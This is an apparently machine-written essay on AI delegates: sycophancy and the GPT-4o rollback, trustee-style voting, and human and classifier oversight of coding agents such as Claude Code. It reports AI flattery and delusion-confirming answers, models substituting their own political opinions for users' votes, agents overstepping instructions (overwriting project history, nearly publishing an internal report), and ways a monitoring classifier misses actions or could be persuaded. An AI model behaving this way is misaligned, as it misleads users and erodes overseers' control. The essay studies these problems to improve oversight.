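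Guardians also take decisions away from people. Someone who speaks a language that models handle badly, or who has trouble with the menus, can still make their own decisions, so they should have a better delegate or a patient helper instead of a guardian.

A guardian for people not yet born can't consult them, but he can try to leave them choices. Suppose a farming district wants to sell an exporter thirty years of its groundwater for €40 million. A guardian with a veto could insist on a ten-year contract and a limit on pumping, without knowing whether later residents will want farms, factories or a lake. The district might then get €12 million, and the exporter's delegate would look for a district without a guardian. If a neighbouring district draws on the same aquifer, it can sell the water the guardian was trying to save.

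## Pleasing the principal: the GPT-4o rollback and a study of Claude conversations

Unlike a guardian for future residents, the delegate of a living adult hears from the person it represents all the time. She thanks it, argues with it or clicks a thumbs-up button, and developers use such reactions to train their models. A model usually learns first to predict the next word in a vast quantity of text, and developers then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Later they reward it for giving answers that people prefer, often by training a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answers those are. Each reward makes similar answers more likely.

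People usually dislike bad answers, so their reactions are a useful guide for training a model. But these reactions are an approval proxy, meaning that users' expressed satisfaction stands in for their interests. Training on reactions rewards answers that please users even when those answers harm them. A common result is sycophancy, where a model flatters users and agrees with them when frankness would serve them better.

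Suppose a man tells his delegate that he wants to leave his job and open a café. In answer A, the delegate points out that the rent would use up his savings in seven months. In answer B, it praises his courage and offers to draft his resignation letter. On a ten-point scale, A would benefit him by 8 and B by 3, but he rates A 6 and B 7 because A disappoints him.

A developer that goes by ratings will tend to choose B, and will do so more reliably as it collects more ratings. Suppose that among users like him, A averages 6 and B averages 7, with individual ratings normally distributed around those averages with a standard deviation of 2. If the developer compares one rating of each answer, it picks B about 64 per cent of the time, and users gain 4.8 on average. If it compares the averages of 25 ratings of each, it picks B about 96 per cent of the time, and the average gain falls to 3.2. The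 average gain would be 5.5 if the developer chose by tossing a coin.

Ratings also can't show whether a model is trying to help its user or to please him, since both motives lead to the same answer whenever the truth is welcome. A delegate that seeks approval can therefore be mistaken for an intent-aligned one for a long time.

### Optimising part of what someone wants

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out when this kind of loss is unavoidable. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and wants more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs among them. She gives a robot a goal that mentions only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. The robot then keeps changing the world to score higher on that goal.

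Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes, but two are enough to show the pattern. Suppose an assistant's answers have warmth w and accuracy a, and are worth w + a to the user. An answer has limited room for both, so w² + a² can't exceed 100. Ratings reflect warmth alone. The assistant starts with a warmth of 2 and an accuracy of 9.8, so its answers are worth 11.8. Training on ratings raises the warmth, and the value climbs to 14.1 when both are about 7.1. After that, each gain in warmth reduces accuracy by a larger amount, so the value falls. When warmth reaches 10, accuracy is zero and the answers are worth 10, less than at the start, even though the ratings rose throughout.

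Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its goal ends up at its lowest possible value. They also prove that it can leave the person worse off than any level she cares to name. Two conditions are needed:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with a utility of at least u is compact. This tends to be true when each attribute matters less to her, or costs more to increase, the more of it she has.
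- At least one of the missing attributes can fall far enough. In the example accuracy stops at zero, which limits the damage, but an assistant that gives harmful advice can do much worse than that.

When both conditions are met, it makes no difference how the robot optimises or which attributes the person chose to mention, as long as she left one out.

Two of the theorem's assumptions fit chatbots poorly. The robot optimises forever, whereas developers eventually stop training, perhaps while warmth is still doing users good. The robot's goal also ignores the missing attributes completely, but a user who catches a mistake will click thumbs-down, so real ratings do reward accuracy that users can check. The theorem is therefore most worrying for the things they can't check. A delegate that knows far more than its principal will do many things she can't judge, and her ratings won't reflect most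 of them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two remedies. If the robot can leave every attribute its goal doesn't mention as it found it, any gain on its goal is a real gain, though nobody knows how to make a robot do this reliably. Alternatively, the person can tell the robot to work on whatever she cares about most at the moment, and keep updating that goal before the world has changed much. This is sure to help only if the robot wastes nothing, it changes the world slowly enough for her to react, and she remains able to change its goal.

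### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, is a well-known case of an approval proxy going wrong. The updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, as OpenAI describes in its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By OpenAI's count, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

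OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed the model's memory of earlier conversations and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. OpenAI wrote this within a week of withdrawing the update and reported no experiment that separated the changes, so outsiders can't tell how much the new signal contributed.

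OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. Its offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI sided with the users and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

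The trial on users was a weak safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had added to the training. A model that has learned to please people will do well on a test of whether people are pleased. The testers' unease was more informative because they were judging the model against OpenAI's written principles for its behaviour.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model's behaviour fell short. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It cited safety concerns, including mental health and emotional over-reliance on the model. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when users responded well.

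Users also helped expose the problem. OpenAI was watching their feedback that weekend and thanked those who had spoken up. Someone can enjoy a compliment and still object to the flattery after seeing that the model has complimented hundreds of other people too. The pattern was easy to spot because the update reached everyone at once. A delegate that learned to flatter each principal differently would be harder to catch.

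### How sycophantic models are in 2026

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini under different standing instructions. One version had no special instructions. An "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement and to keep its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. A "hard-sycophantic" version was told to agree even at the expense of the facts. The table shows how often each version agreed with users' stated opinions in one set of questions, and how accurately it answered factual questions when a user kept challenging its answers.

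| Version | Agreed with the user's opinion | Accurate under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 89.5% | 8.7% |

Agreeing with someone isn't always a fault, since they may be right. The last column is more troubling. GPT-5.4-mini was far more accurate under pressure when given a paragraph of instructions, so without them it must often have given up answers it could have defended.

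Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss topics such as a four-day week with one of the versions, and another 198 use one for feedback on emails they had written. They also included a fourth version, which was supportive but could still criticise gently. People rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and trusted it less than the ordinary version, which had no special instructions. But they didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one. On this evidence, a company would lose approval by making its model franker but wouldn't gain any by making it more flattering.

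The objective version also didn't lead to significantly better emails, and people changed their opinions about equally often with either version. The emails were short complaints about headphones, with little at stake. The harm is easier to see in personal matters. According to Naveed and Fain's summary of a study by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic AI made people in a quarrel more confident that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) adds that the AI systems in the study endorsed users' actions more often than humans did, even when those actions were unsafe or unethical.

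In ordinary use, sycophancy depends heavily on the topic. Anthropic examined requests for personal guidance in a sample of Claude conversations from March and April 2026, using an automatic classifier that judged sycophancy partly by whether Claude pushed back and kept to its position when challenged. It found sycophancy in 9 per cent of conversations overall, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic also reports that Claude Opus 4.7, which was trained on new data about guidance, was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance and improved on other topics too. The company was grading its own models, but the result suggests that developers can reduce sycophancy when they look for it.

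They may have to look at what happens in training before the ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three families of small open models. After fine-tuning on example answers, the models already had at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy score they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only 4 of 9 comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest late increase came from a further stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers, after which one model agreed with users' opinions 94 per cent of the time, up from 82 per cent after preference training.

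Yang, Zehr and colleagues also identified a pattern of activity inside each model that accompanies sycophantic answers, and measured how strongly the training data triggered it. The datasets that triggered it most were all collections of example answers. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove the examples caused the sycophancy.

These findings are consistent with OpenAI's account. Ratings can make a model more sycophantic even if it was already fairly sycophantic, and ratings from hundreds of millions of users may have a different effect from the fixed preference data used for small open models. A model can also learn to seek approval from the example answers it is trained on. OpenAI writes that humans or existing models produce these answers, and an existing model may already have learned to please. Removing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from training would therefore not be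 enough to make an AI delegate frank.

### What people rate highly

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs that Claude was weakening its users' hold on their own lives. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out conversations that were plainly irrelevant, and another rated the rest as showing no, mild, moderate or severe potential for three kinds of disempowerment:

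- Reality distortion, where the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs. In severe cases, Claude confirmed delusions about surveillance or a divine mission.
- Value judgment distortion, where the user hands moral judgments to the AI, for instance by asking it whether a partner is a bad person.
- Action distortion, where the user hands over decisions and actions that depend on her values, such as what to write to an estranged brother.

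On a test set, more than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimates that severe reality distortion potential, the most common kind, occurred in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations. The other two kinds occurred in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Sharma and colleagues point out that, at the first rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 severe cases of reality distortion potential. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5 per cent of those about health, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

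Conversations with the potential to disempower someone don't always cause harm, and this distinction matters especially for delegates. People use delegates to act for them, so one that handled its principal's personal affairs would often fall into the third category. Sharma and colleagues compare the AI to a doctor, who controls a patient's medicines and much of what the patient knows about his own health. Whether this disempowers the patient depends on whether the doctor acts in his interest. The researchers found explicit signs of harm in fewer conversations, about 1 in 2,000 for reality distortion and 1 in 5,600 for action distortion. Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, with comments such as "it wasn't me". These rates are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets a message may never return to tell the chatbot.

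In conversations with reality distortion potential, Claude rarely made things up. More often, the user sought confirmation, Claude gave it, and the user built on it, so the claims grew as the conversation went on. This form of sycophancy has much larger consequences than flattering a user about an email.

To find out what users thought of such conversations, Sharma and colleagues looked at more than 500,000 that people had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when the conversation contained signs, often regret, that users had acted against their own values or judgment. But it was again above average when users had visibly come to believe something false.

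Only some users leave ratings, and each rating covers a whole conversation, so someone may have liked the good parts of a conversation that also contained bad advice. Users also didn't see a franker alternative. Still, the results show that thumbs-down ratings are not a reliable way to detect this kind of harm.

In a further, more reassuring test, Sharma and colleagues had Claude write 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers then chose among them. Giving it more answers to choose from, which is a stronger form of selection, barely changed how often it chose a disempowering one. Unlike the developer in the café example, it didn't push the answers towards B, nor did it push them towards A.

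The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. Newer models, a change in who leaves ratings, or users' growing willingness to confide in Claude may have contributed. Sharma and colleagues connect these patterns with gradual disempowerment. They expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before competing with AI alone. If those teams are more productive but their work no longer reflects their human members' values, more and more of the economy could drift away from human values while people are still nominally in charge.

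### Asking later

Perhaps developers ask for people's opinions too soon. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the rollback, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Sharma and colleagues also want training to account for how things turn out for users, and suggest that assistants check in with users from time to time.

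The low ratings from people who had regrets support this. If the man with the café looks back after a year and rates A at 8 and B at 2, a developer that selects on those ratings will pick A, and collecting more such ratings will now help the man. Asking people again at intervals also resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy, in which the person keeps revising the goal.

Waiting works only if events reveal the mistake. A user who believes her colleagues are spying on her may be more convinced a year later. The man who follows answer A never opens the café, so he never sees it fail, and he may spend years thinking his delegate talked him out of a great idea. In Project Deal, people who saw their results from both models still showed no clear preference for the better one. Within a year, a rival's AI may also have changed what the man wants.

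Long-term feedback is also hard to use in practice. If a company asks a user about a conversation a year later, it may already have replaced the model, and so much else will have happened to the user that the company can learn little about that conversation from the answer. A company may also be tempted to measure long-term satisfaction by whether people keep paying, but people also keep paying when they have become dependent, for example when they can no longer decide what to eat without their delegate.

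Developers could instead help people judge better when they give their ratings. Before the man rates the two answers, a second AI could show him a café's likely accounts for its first year. His rating would take a few minutes longer but reflect more of what matters to him. This corresponds roughly to the preferences on reflection that Christiano had in mind. It works only if the second AI doesn't flatter him either and he reads the accounts.

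### Acting on long-term interests

A delegate could also ignore ratings and act as a trustee, using its own judgment of what is good for its principal instead of following the principal's views. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Suyash Fulay and colleagues at MIT compared the two approaches, using "delegate" only for an agent that follows the principal's views. They had GPT-4o invent 100 American voters with detailed biographies, then asked four models from OpenAI and Anthropic to vote on proposals on their behalf. Some proposals were contested, such as raising the minimum wage. The others concerned five subjects on which experts largely agree, including vaccination and carbon emissions.

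As a mouthpiece, the model predicted how the person described would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well off that person would be after a "yes" and after a "no", on a scale from 0 to 100, in each of the next six five-year periods. In one of the two methods that Fulay and colleagues used, the six scores were then combined as

U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + … + α⁵u₅

where u₀ is the score for the first period and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. The model voted for whichever option had the higher total. Suppose a new railway would raise a woman's taxes at first, so "yes" scores 30 in the first period and 70 in each of the others, while "no" scores 50 throughout. If α is 1, "yes" wins by 380 to 300. If α is 0.3, "no" wins by 71 to 60. The designer who sets α therefore decides her vote, and the scores themselves are the model's guesses.

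On the contested proposals, trustees that gave the long term full weight moved towards the model's own opinion, meaning its vote when it represented nobody. Average support for more immigration rose from 59 per cent with mouthpieces to 92 per cent with trustees. The effect varied widely between groups of voters. The table shows how often votes on contested proposals matched the model's own opinion, averaged over the four models.

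| Voters | Mouthpiece | Trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

The models mostly leaned liberal, so a Republican had far more to lose from a trustee than a Democrat did. Trustees also replaced the views of poorer voters, whose main influence may be their vote, more often than those of richer voters.

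On subjects where experts agree, trustees moved towards the experts' view. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75 per cent to nearly 100. Fulay and colleagues see this as the benefit of trusteeship, but their experiment can't separate it from the bias. Every model's own opinion on these subjects already matched the expert consensus, so a trustee that followed only its own opinion would have produced the same result. A better test would use questions on which the model is wrong and the experts are right.

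The voters were also invented, so nobody could ask them whether the trustees had served them well. Real voters might have accepted some of the changes after hearing the reasons for them. But a trustee shared by millions of people would give the company that trains it considerable political power. Fulay and colleagues warn of paternalism and think users should know when a system is exercising its own judgment on their behalf.

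Sharma and colleagues object to paternalism for a related reason. They think people have to discover their own values, so an AI that substitutes its judgment for the user's can disempower her even if it means well. Making a delegate more paternalistic so that it flatters less could therefore disempower its user, just as flattery can.

### Frank advice and the principal's decision

A delegate can avoid much of this conflict by separating its advice from its actions. It tells the man plainly that his savings would last seven months, and if he still wants the café, it negotiates the best lease it can get. Greenblatt's proposed representatives would work much like this.

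The separation is harder to maintain when the delegate acts without asking, as it must for most small decisions. It then has to guess whether its principal would want what she usually asks for or what would be better for her. Advice also doesn't help a principal who approves everything without reading it. And frank delegates are harder to sell, because people in Naveed and Fain's experiments found the frank version less satisfying.

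Letting people choose how frank their delegates should be would help, especially if they chose before they had anything at stake. The man could ask for blunt advice in January and get it in June, when he has found premises for the café and wants to hear that they are perfect. But if he can change the setting in June, he may do so just when he most needs the advice. The delegate could make him wait a week before the change took effect. That would be slightly paternalistic, though he could have agreed to the rule in January too.

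## Reviewing each decision or letting the agent run: evidence from coding agents

Frank advice helps a principal only if she reads it, and a delegate that works all day can produce far more than she has time to read. The comprehension gap is the difference between what a delegate does and what its principal can follow in the time available. It can arise because the work is too difficult for her or because there is too much of it. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) expect AI to produce more than experts can look at long before it produces anything they couldn't understand.

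Programmers already have to choose between reviewing each of an agent's decisions and letting it run. A coding agent is a delegate that writes software, runs it and fixes what goes wrong. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions AI agents take through Anthropic's public developer interface, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026). Coding agents also leave detailed records, so researchers can measure how closely people supervise them.

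An agent's code is relatively easy to check, because a programmer can run it and see whether it works. Anthropic points out that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort. If programmers can't keep up with their agents, people whose delegates negotiate leases will probably find it even harder.

### Permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93 per cent of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 per cent. These figures alone don't show whether users reviewed the prompts carefully. If 97 per cent of the commands were harmless, a user who read every prompt carefully would also approve 97 per cent of them.

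Anthropic therefore tested whether people notice a command that they should refuse. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command came early in a session and about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more other prompts. An AI check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent, including 800 that testers had approved. It let through 6 that testers had refused.

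Anthropic published these results to explain a change to its own product. The testers also worked in a practice environment where they had nothing to lose, and an engineer guarding her employer's customer records would presumably do better. But the stakes were equally low throughout each session, so they don't explain why the testers got worse as they saw more prompts.

A quarter of interactive sessions already began with permission checks switched off, and 62 per cent of users had at some point either switched them off or told Claude Code to stop asking about certain commands. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on its individual and team plans. In this mode, an AI classifier reviews the riskier actions in place of the user. If it blocks three in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

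Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it submits for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual commands. Some of them have probably just changed their minds, so the 39 per cent doesn't measure how many mistakes they catch, but it does suggest that they read the plans. A plan is a few paragraphs in ordinary language, whereas the effect of a command may depend on files the user has never opened.

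### What experienced users do

People let Claude Code run more freely as they get used to it. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, users with fewer than 50 sessions behind them approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the point where the agent stops.)

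Anthropic interprets this as a change of method. As users gain experience, they move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. But experienced users may also set harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, which would need more interruptions even if users watched no more closely. The Decoder, a technology news site, emphasised that experienced users don't intervene much more often. They still leave about 91 per cent of turns alone. Users most commonly interrupt to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 per cent of interruptions). Another 17 per cent of interruptions happen because the agent is slow, stuck or doing too much.

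People supervise agents less on complex tasks, which are harder to follow, than on simple ones. On Anthropic's developer interface, a person was involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67 per cent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labelled them as having human involvement when there was none.

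Claude Code partly makes up for this by stopping to ask questions, which it does more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The principal therefore hears about problems when the delegate is unsure, but not about mistakes it makes confidently.

### A company that doubled its output

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program that colleagues traditionally review before merging them into the main version. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

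By April 2026 the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. Part of that increase came from changes that affected the whole company. He et al. compared developers only with coworkers in the same month and estimated that using AI had multiplied a developer's output by 1.46.

The company's total volume grew 3.1 times, because it also had more developers, but the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times. The table shows how review changed.

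| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

About half of all pull requests received a person's approval without any comment, both earlier and later.

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. If the shares in the table apply to those dates, people commented on 39 of the first 100 and about 65 of the later 310. Reviewers were therefore doing more work, but the number of pull requests that no person reviewed also rose, from 11 to about 99.

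None of this did visible damage. He et al. describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it is a weak measure of quality once reviewers have become more lenient. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, are more informative, and their share of pull requests fell slightly. Perhaps the reviews that disappeared had rarely caught anything important. But a revert happens only when somebody notices a fault and undoes the change, so the count misses code that works today but that nobody will understand when it has to change. He et al. conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly, but they don't rule out harm that appears more slowly.

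Studies of open-source software, where anyone can propose a change through a pull request, give mixed evidence on how closely people review AI-written code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people with AI help closed without any explicit review. Those from contributors who owned little of the code got less scrutiny than those from core members, though one would expect them to get more. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five coding agents drew more comments on average than human ones, even though maintainers merged them faster.

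Both findings can be true if reviewers write many comments on a few pull requests and none on the rest. Comment counts can also mislead because bots now write many of the comments, including about half of those at the company He and colleagues studied. In leading open-source AI projects, Bodkin and colleagues found that the number of human review comments per line of code fell as the volume of code rose.

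### Between reading everything and reading nothing

Suppose a delegate runs a lettings business with several hundred flats. It makes 2,000 decisions a day, including replies to tenants, repair orders and rent changes, and four of them are bad. If the owner needs two minutes to review each decision, reviewing them all would take 67 hours a day, so she would have to hire eight people and trust their judgement instead. If she tried to do it alone by clicking faster, she would probably end up like Anthropic's testers.

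She could review a random 5 per cent. That is 100 decisions, which take 3 hours and 20 minutes. The chance that her sample includes at least one of the four bad decisions is

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19

or about 19 per cent. She also has to recognise it when she sees it. If she were no better at this than the testers, her chance of catching a bad decision on a given day would be about 3 per cent.

Sampling works much better against a fault that persists. If the delegate makes four bad decisions every day, she has an 87 per cent chance of sampling at least one within ten days and a 99 per cent chance within 23. Bodkin and colleagues rely on this when they propose auditing AI companies by sampling. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding a failure. If one in twenty would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits. But sampling gives little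 protection against a single disastrous decision, such as selling the building.

Another method is to review only exceptions, the decisions that an automatic check has flagged. In Anthropic's tests of an early version of auto mode, the classifier missed 17 per cent of the actions in which Claude Code had actually overstepped its instructions, and blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary ones. An equally accurate check on the lettings business would flag about three of the four bad decisions a day, along with eight harmless ones. The owner could review all of these in under 25 minutes, but the check would miss about two bad decisions every three days. These rates may not carry over to lettings, and the 17 per cent comes from only 52 cases.

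The least demanding method is to set a mandate and audit the results. The owner might forbid evictions, limit rent increases to 4 per cent and repairs to €2,000, and have an accountant check the books every quarter. This takes her almost no time from day to day. But the mandate covers only the problems she foresaw, and the audit finds damage after it has happened.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, argue that the right amount of oversight depends on the task. Oversight should be stricter when the result can't be undone, as with a sent email or a completed trade, or when it is hard to check. A draft email needs less, and an automatic checker can verify a mathematical proof. So the owner doesn't need one method for the whole business. She could check a sample of the replies to tenants, review unusual rents and sign every contract of sale herself.

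The review method also determines how many delegates the owner can supervise. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "span of control" from the study of organisations, where it means the number of workers one manager can effectively manage. If the owner works eight hours a day and spends two minutes on each decision she reviews, she could fully review about an eighth of one such delegate's work. She could supervise two delegates by sampling 5 per cent of their decisions, or about twenty by reviewing only exceptions.

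Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, describes a stage of AI adoption in which hundreds to thousands of agents run while people review only the exceptions. According to Bodkin and colleagues, he says Anthropic is pushing towards it. With 500 delegates like the one in the example, reviewing the exceptions alone would take about 190 hours a day. Somebody would have to make the check less sensitive or let another AI deal with the exceptions.

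### AI that explains or checks other AI

Researchers at AI companies already use AI to read what AI has written. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who says he barely looks at raw code any more. They also quote a pseudonymous colleague of his, who sees no real choice but to have a second copy of OpenAI's Astra model read what the first copy wrote.

A second AI can prevent accidents. Auto mode once stopped Claude from publishing an internal report on a public website after an upload to a company drive had failed. Anthropic designed the classifier to receive the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent couldn't persuade it. The classifier did worse when Anthropic included the explanations and the results of the actions.

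A second check helps only if it catches some of the cases the first one misses. If a delegate's own caution and a separate check would each miss 10 per cent of dangerous actions, and their mistakes were unrelated, only 1 per cent would get past both. If both ran on the same model and had the same blind spots, as many as 10 per cent could get through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly classed the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. In one case, a user had asked Claude to "clean up" a pull request, and Claude took this to include overwriting the project's history. A delegate and a checker that interpret a vague request in the same way will both make this mistake.

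The user of auto mode doesn't understand her agent any better than before. She has added a second delegate to watch the first, and she has to trust it without being able to follow its work either. This can still be worthwhile, because the second delegate has a narrower task that is easier to test. But it protects her mainly against actions that anybody would call dangerous. It will stop the lettings delegate from deleting the accounts, but it won't detect that the owner's business has gradually turned into one that rents to tourists.

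An explanation can do more if it takes much less time to check than to find. The delegate that found the rule change on page 140 of the shipping company's document could show the shareholder the clause, which he could read in a minute. Many business decisions can't be checked by reading a single clause. If the delegate sets a rent by weighing 300 small considerations, a short explanation has to leave most of them out, and the owner can't tell whether the important ones are missing.

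Comprehension audits would show which kind of explanation people are getting. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick a piece of research at an AI company and question the people responsible for it, much as in a thesis defence. The staff may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer the questions. For every important aspect of the design, at least one of them must be able to explain what it does and why they chose it. If no one can, the company stops releasing anything that depends on that work until someone can. The auditors give little notice, to test what people understood when they approved the work rather than what they could memorise afterwards. If staff who had learned about the code from an AI's explanations passed, the explanations would have restored their understanding.

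No company had adopted such a rule when Bodkin and colleagues wrote, so nobody knows how many would pass. They cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well, were worse at finding errors, and on average weren't significantly faster. The audits would at least give people a reason to learn. Bodkin and colleagues also cite an older experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully.

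### When handing over decisions is rational

People are often right to hand decisions to doctors and lawyers whose reasoning they can't follow. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) work out what a principal has to believe about a delegate for this to make sense. They assume that both choose whatever has the highest expected value according to their own beliefs and values.

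In the simplest case, the delegate wants exactly what the principal wants and differs only in its beliefs. The principal should be willing to hand over every possible decision if and only if she totally trusts the delegate, a result that Herrmann and colleagues take from earlier work by Dorst and others. Total trust means that

E_π[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t

for every quantity X and every number t. E(X) is the delegate's estimate of X, and E_π is the principal's own expectation. If she learns that the delegate expects a flat to sell for at least €300,000, she must then expect at least €300,000 too. The same must hold for the outcome of a lawsuit, the date of her death and everything else. If she thinks the delegate is too optimistic about builders, there is some decision about builders that she should keep for herself.

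The condition gets much harder to meet when the delegate may also want different things from the principal. Herrmann and colleagues assume that the delegate knows its own mind and that the range of possible actions is rich enough. They prove that, if the principal is right to hand over every decision, the delegate must prefer one action to another whenever she would after learning exactly what it believes and wants and taking that into account. In such a range of actions, even a slight difference in values matters. If the delegate cares 1 per cent too much about saving money, some pair of options will be so close that the 1 per cent reverses their order.

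Nobody has to hand over every possible decision, though. In one of their examples, Alice may open a box that is equally likely to hold −5, 3 or 8. If she always opens it, she averages 2. If Bob decides for her, he first learns one of the amounts that isn't in the box. If he wanted what Alice wants, he would open it only when the two remaining amounts averaged more than zero, and she would average 2.33. But he either overvalues every outcome by 4 or undervalues it by 3, with equal probability. Alice then averages 1.92, so she should decide for herself. If Bob's bias were somewhat smaller, his information would help her more than his bias hurt her.

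A delegate can also give its principal choices she wouldn't otherwise have, which Herrmann and colleagues call its reach. Suppose Alice can get at three boxes, and opening the right ones would earn her 0.67 per box on average. If Bob can get at those and two better ones, the average rises to 1.9. She would do better using Bob even if he kept 1 each time. Similarly, engineers at the company in He and colleagues' study could now take on work they previously had no time for. Reach can also do harm, since a delegate able to sign contracts could sign one that ruins its principal.

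Herrmann and colleagues admit that real people and AI systems don't reason this neatly. They argue that this strengthens their negative result, since trust will be harder to justify when nobody can tell what the delegate believes or wants. Their result counts against a single delegate that manages someone's whole life without supervision, but it leaves room for delegates with limited jobs.

It also gives the owner of the lettings business a better reason to sample. The 100 decisions she reviews each day will usually not include that day's mistakes, but after a month she will have reviewed over 2,000 and can judge whether the delegate is good enough at setting rents. Herrmann and colleagues suggest learning from repeated decisions in this way, but warn that it works less well as the stakes rise. She can learn little from 2,000 sensible rents about how the delegate would handle a single offer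 for the whole business, and even less if the delegate behaves well only when it expects to be checked.

### The price of keeping control

Review slows people down. Users at Anthropic's business customers that adopted auto mode ship about 25 per cent more pull requests, though the keenest users may have been the most likely to adopt it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests written by AI took about 20 per cent longer than comparable ones to go from first human review to merge. The Decoder reports that human review of code has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

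Figures from He and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much output that company would have lost by keeping its old standard of review. People commented on about 65 pull requests in April 2026 for every 39 in early 2025. If the company had required human comments on 39 per cent of its pull requests, and its reviewers had done no more work than they did, it could have merged about 167 pull requests for every 310 it did merge, a loss of nearly half. A competitor without such a rule would have finished its new features much sooner.

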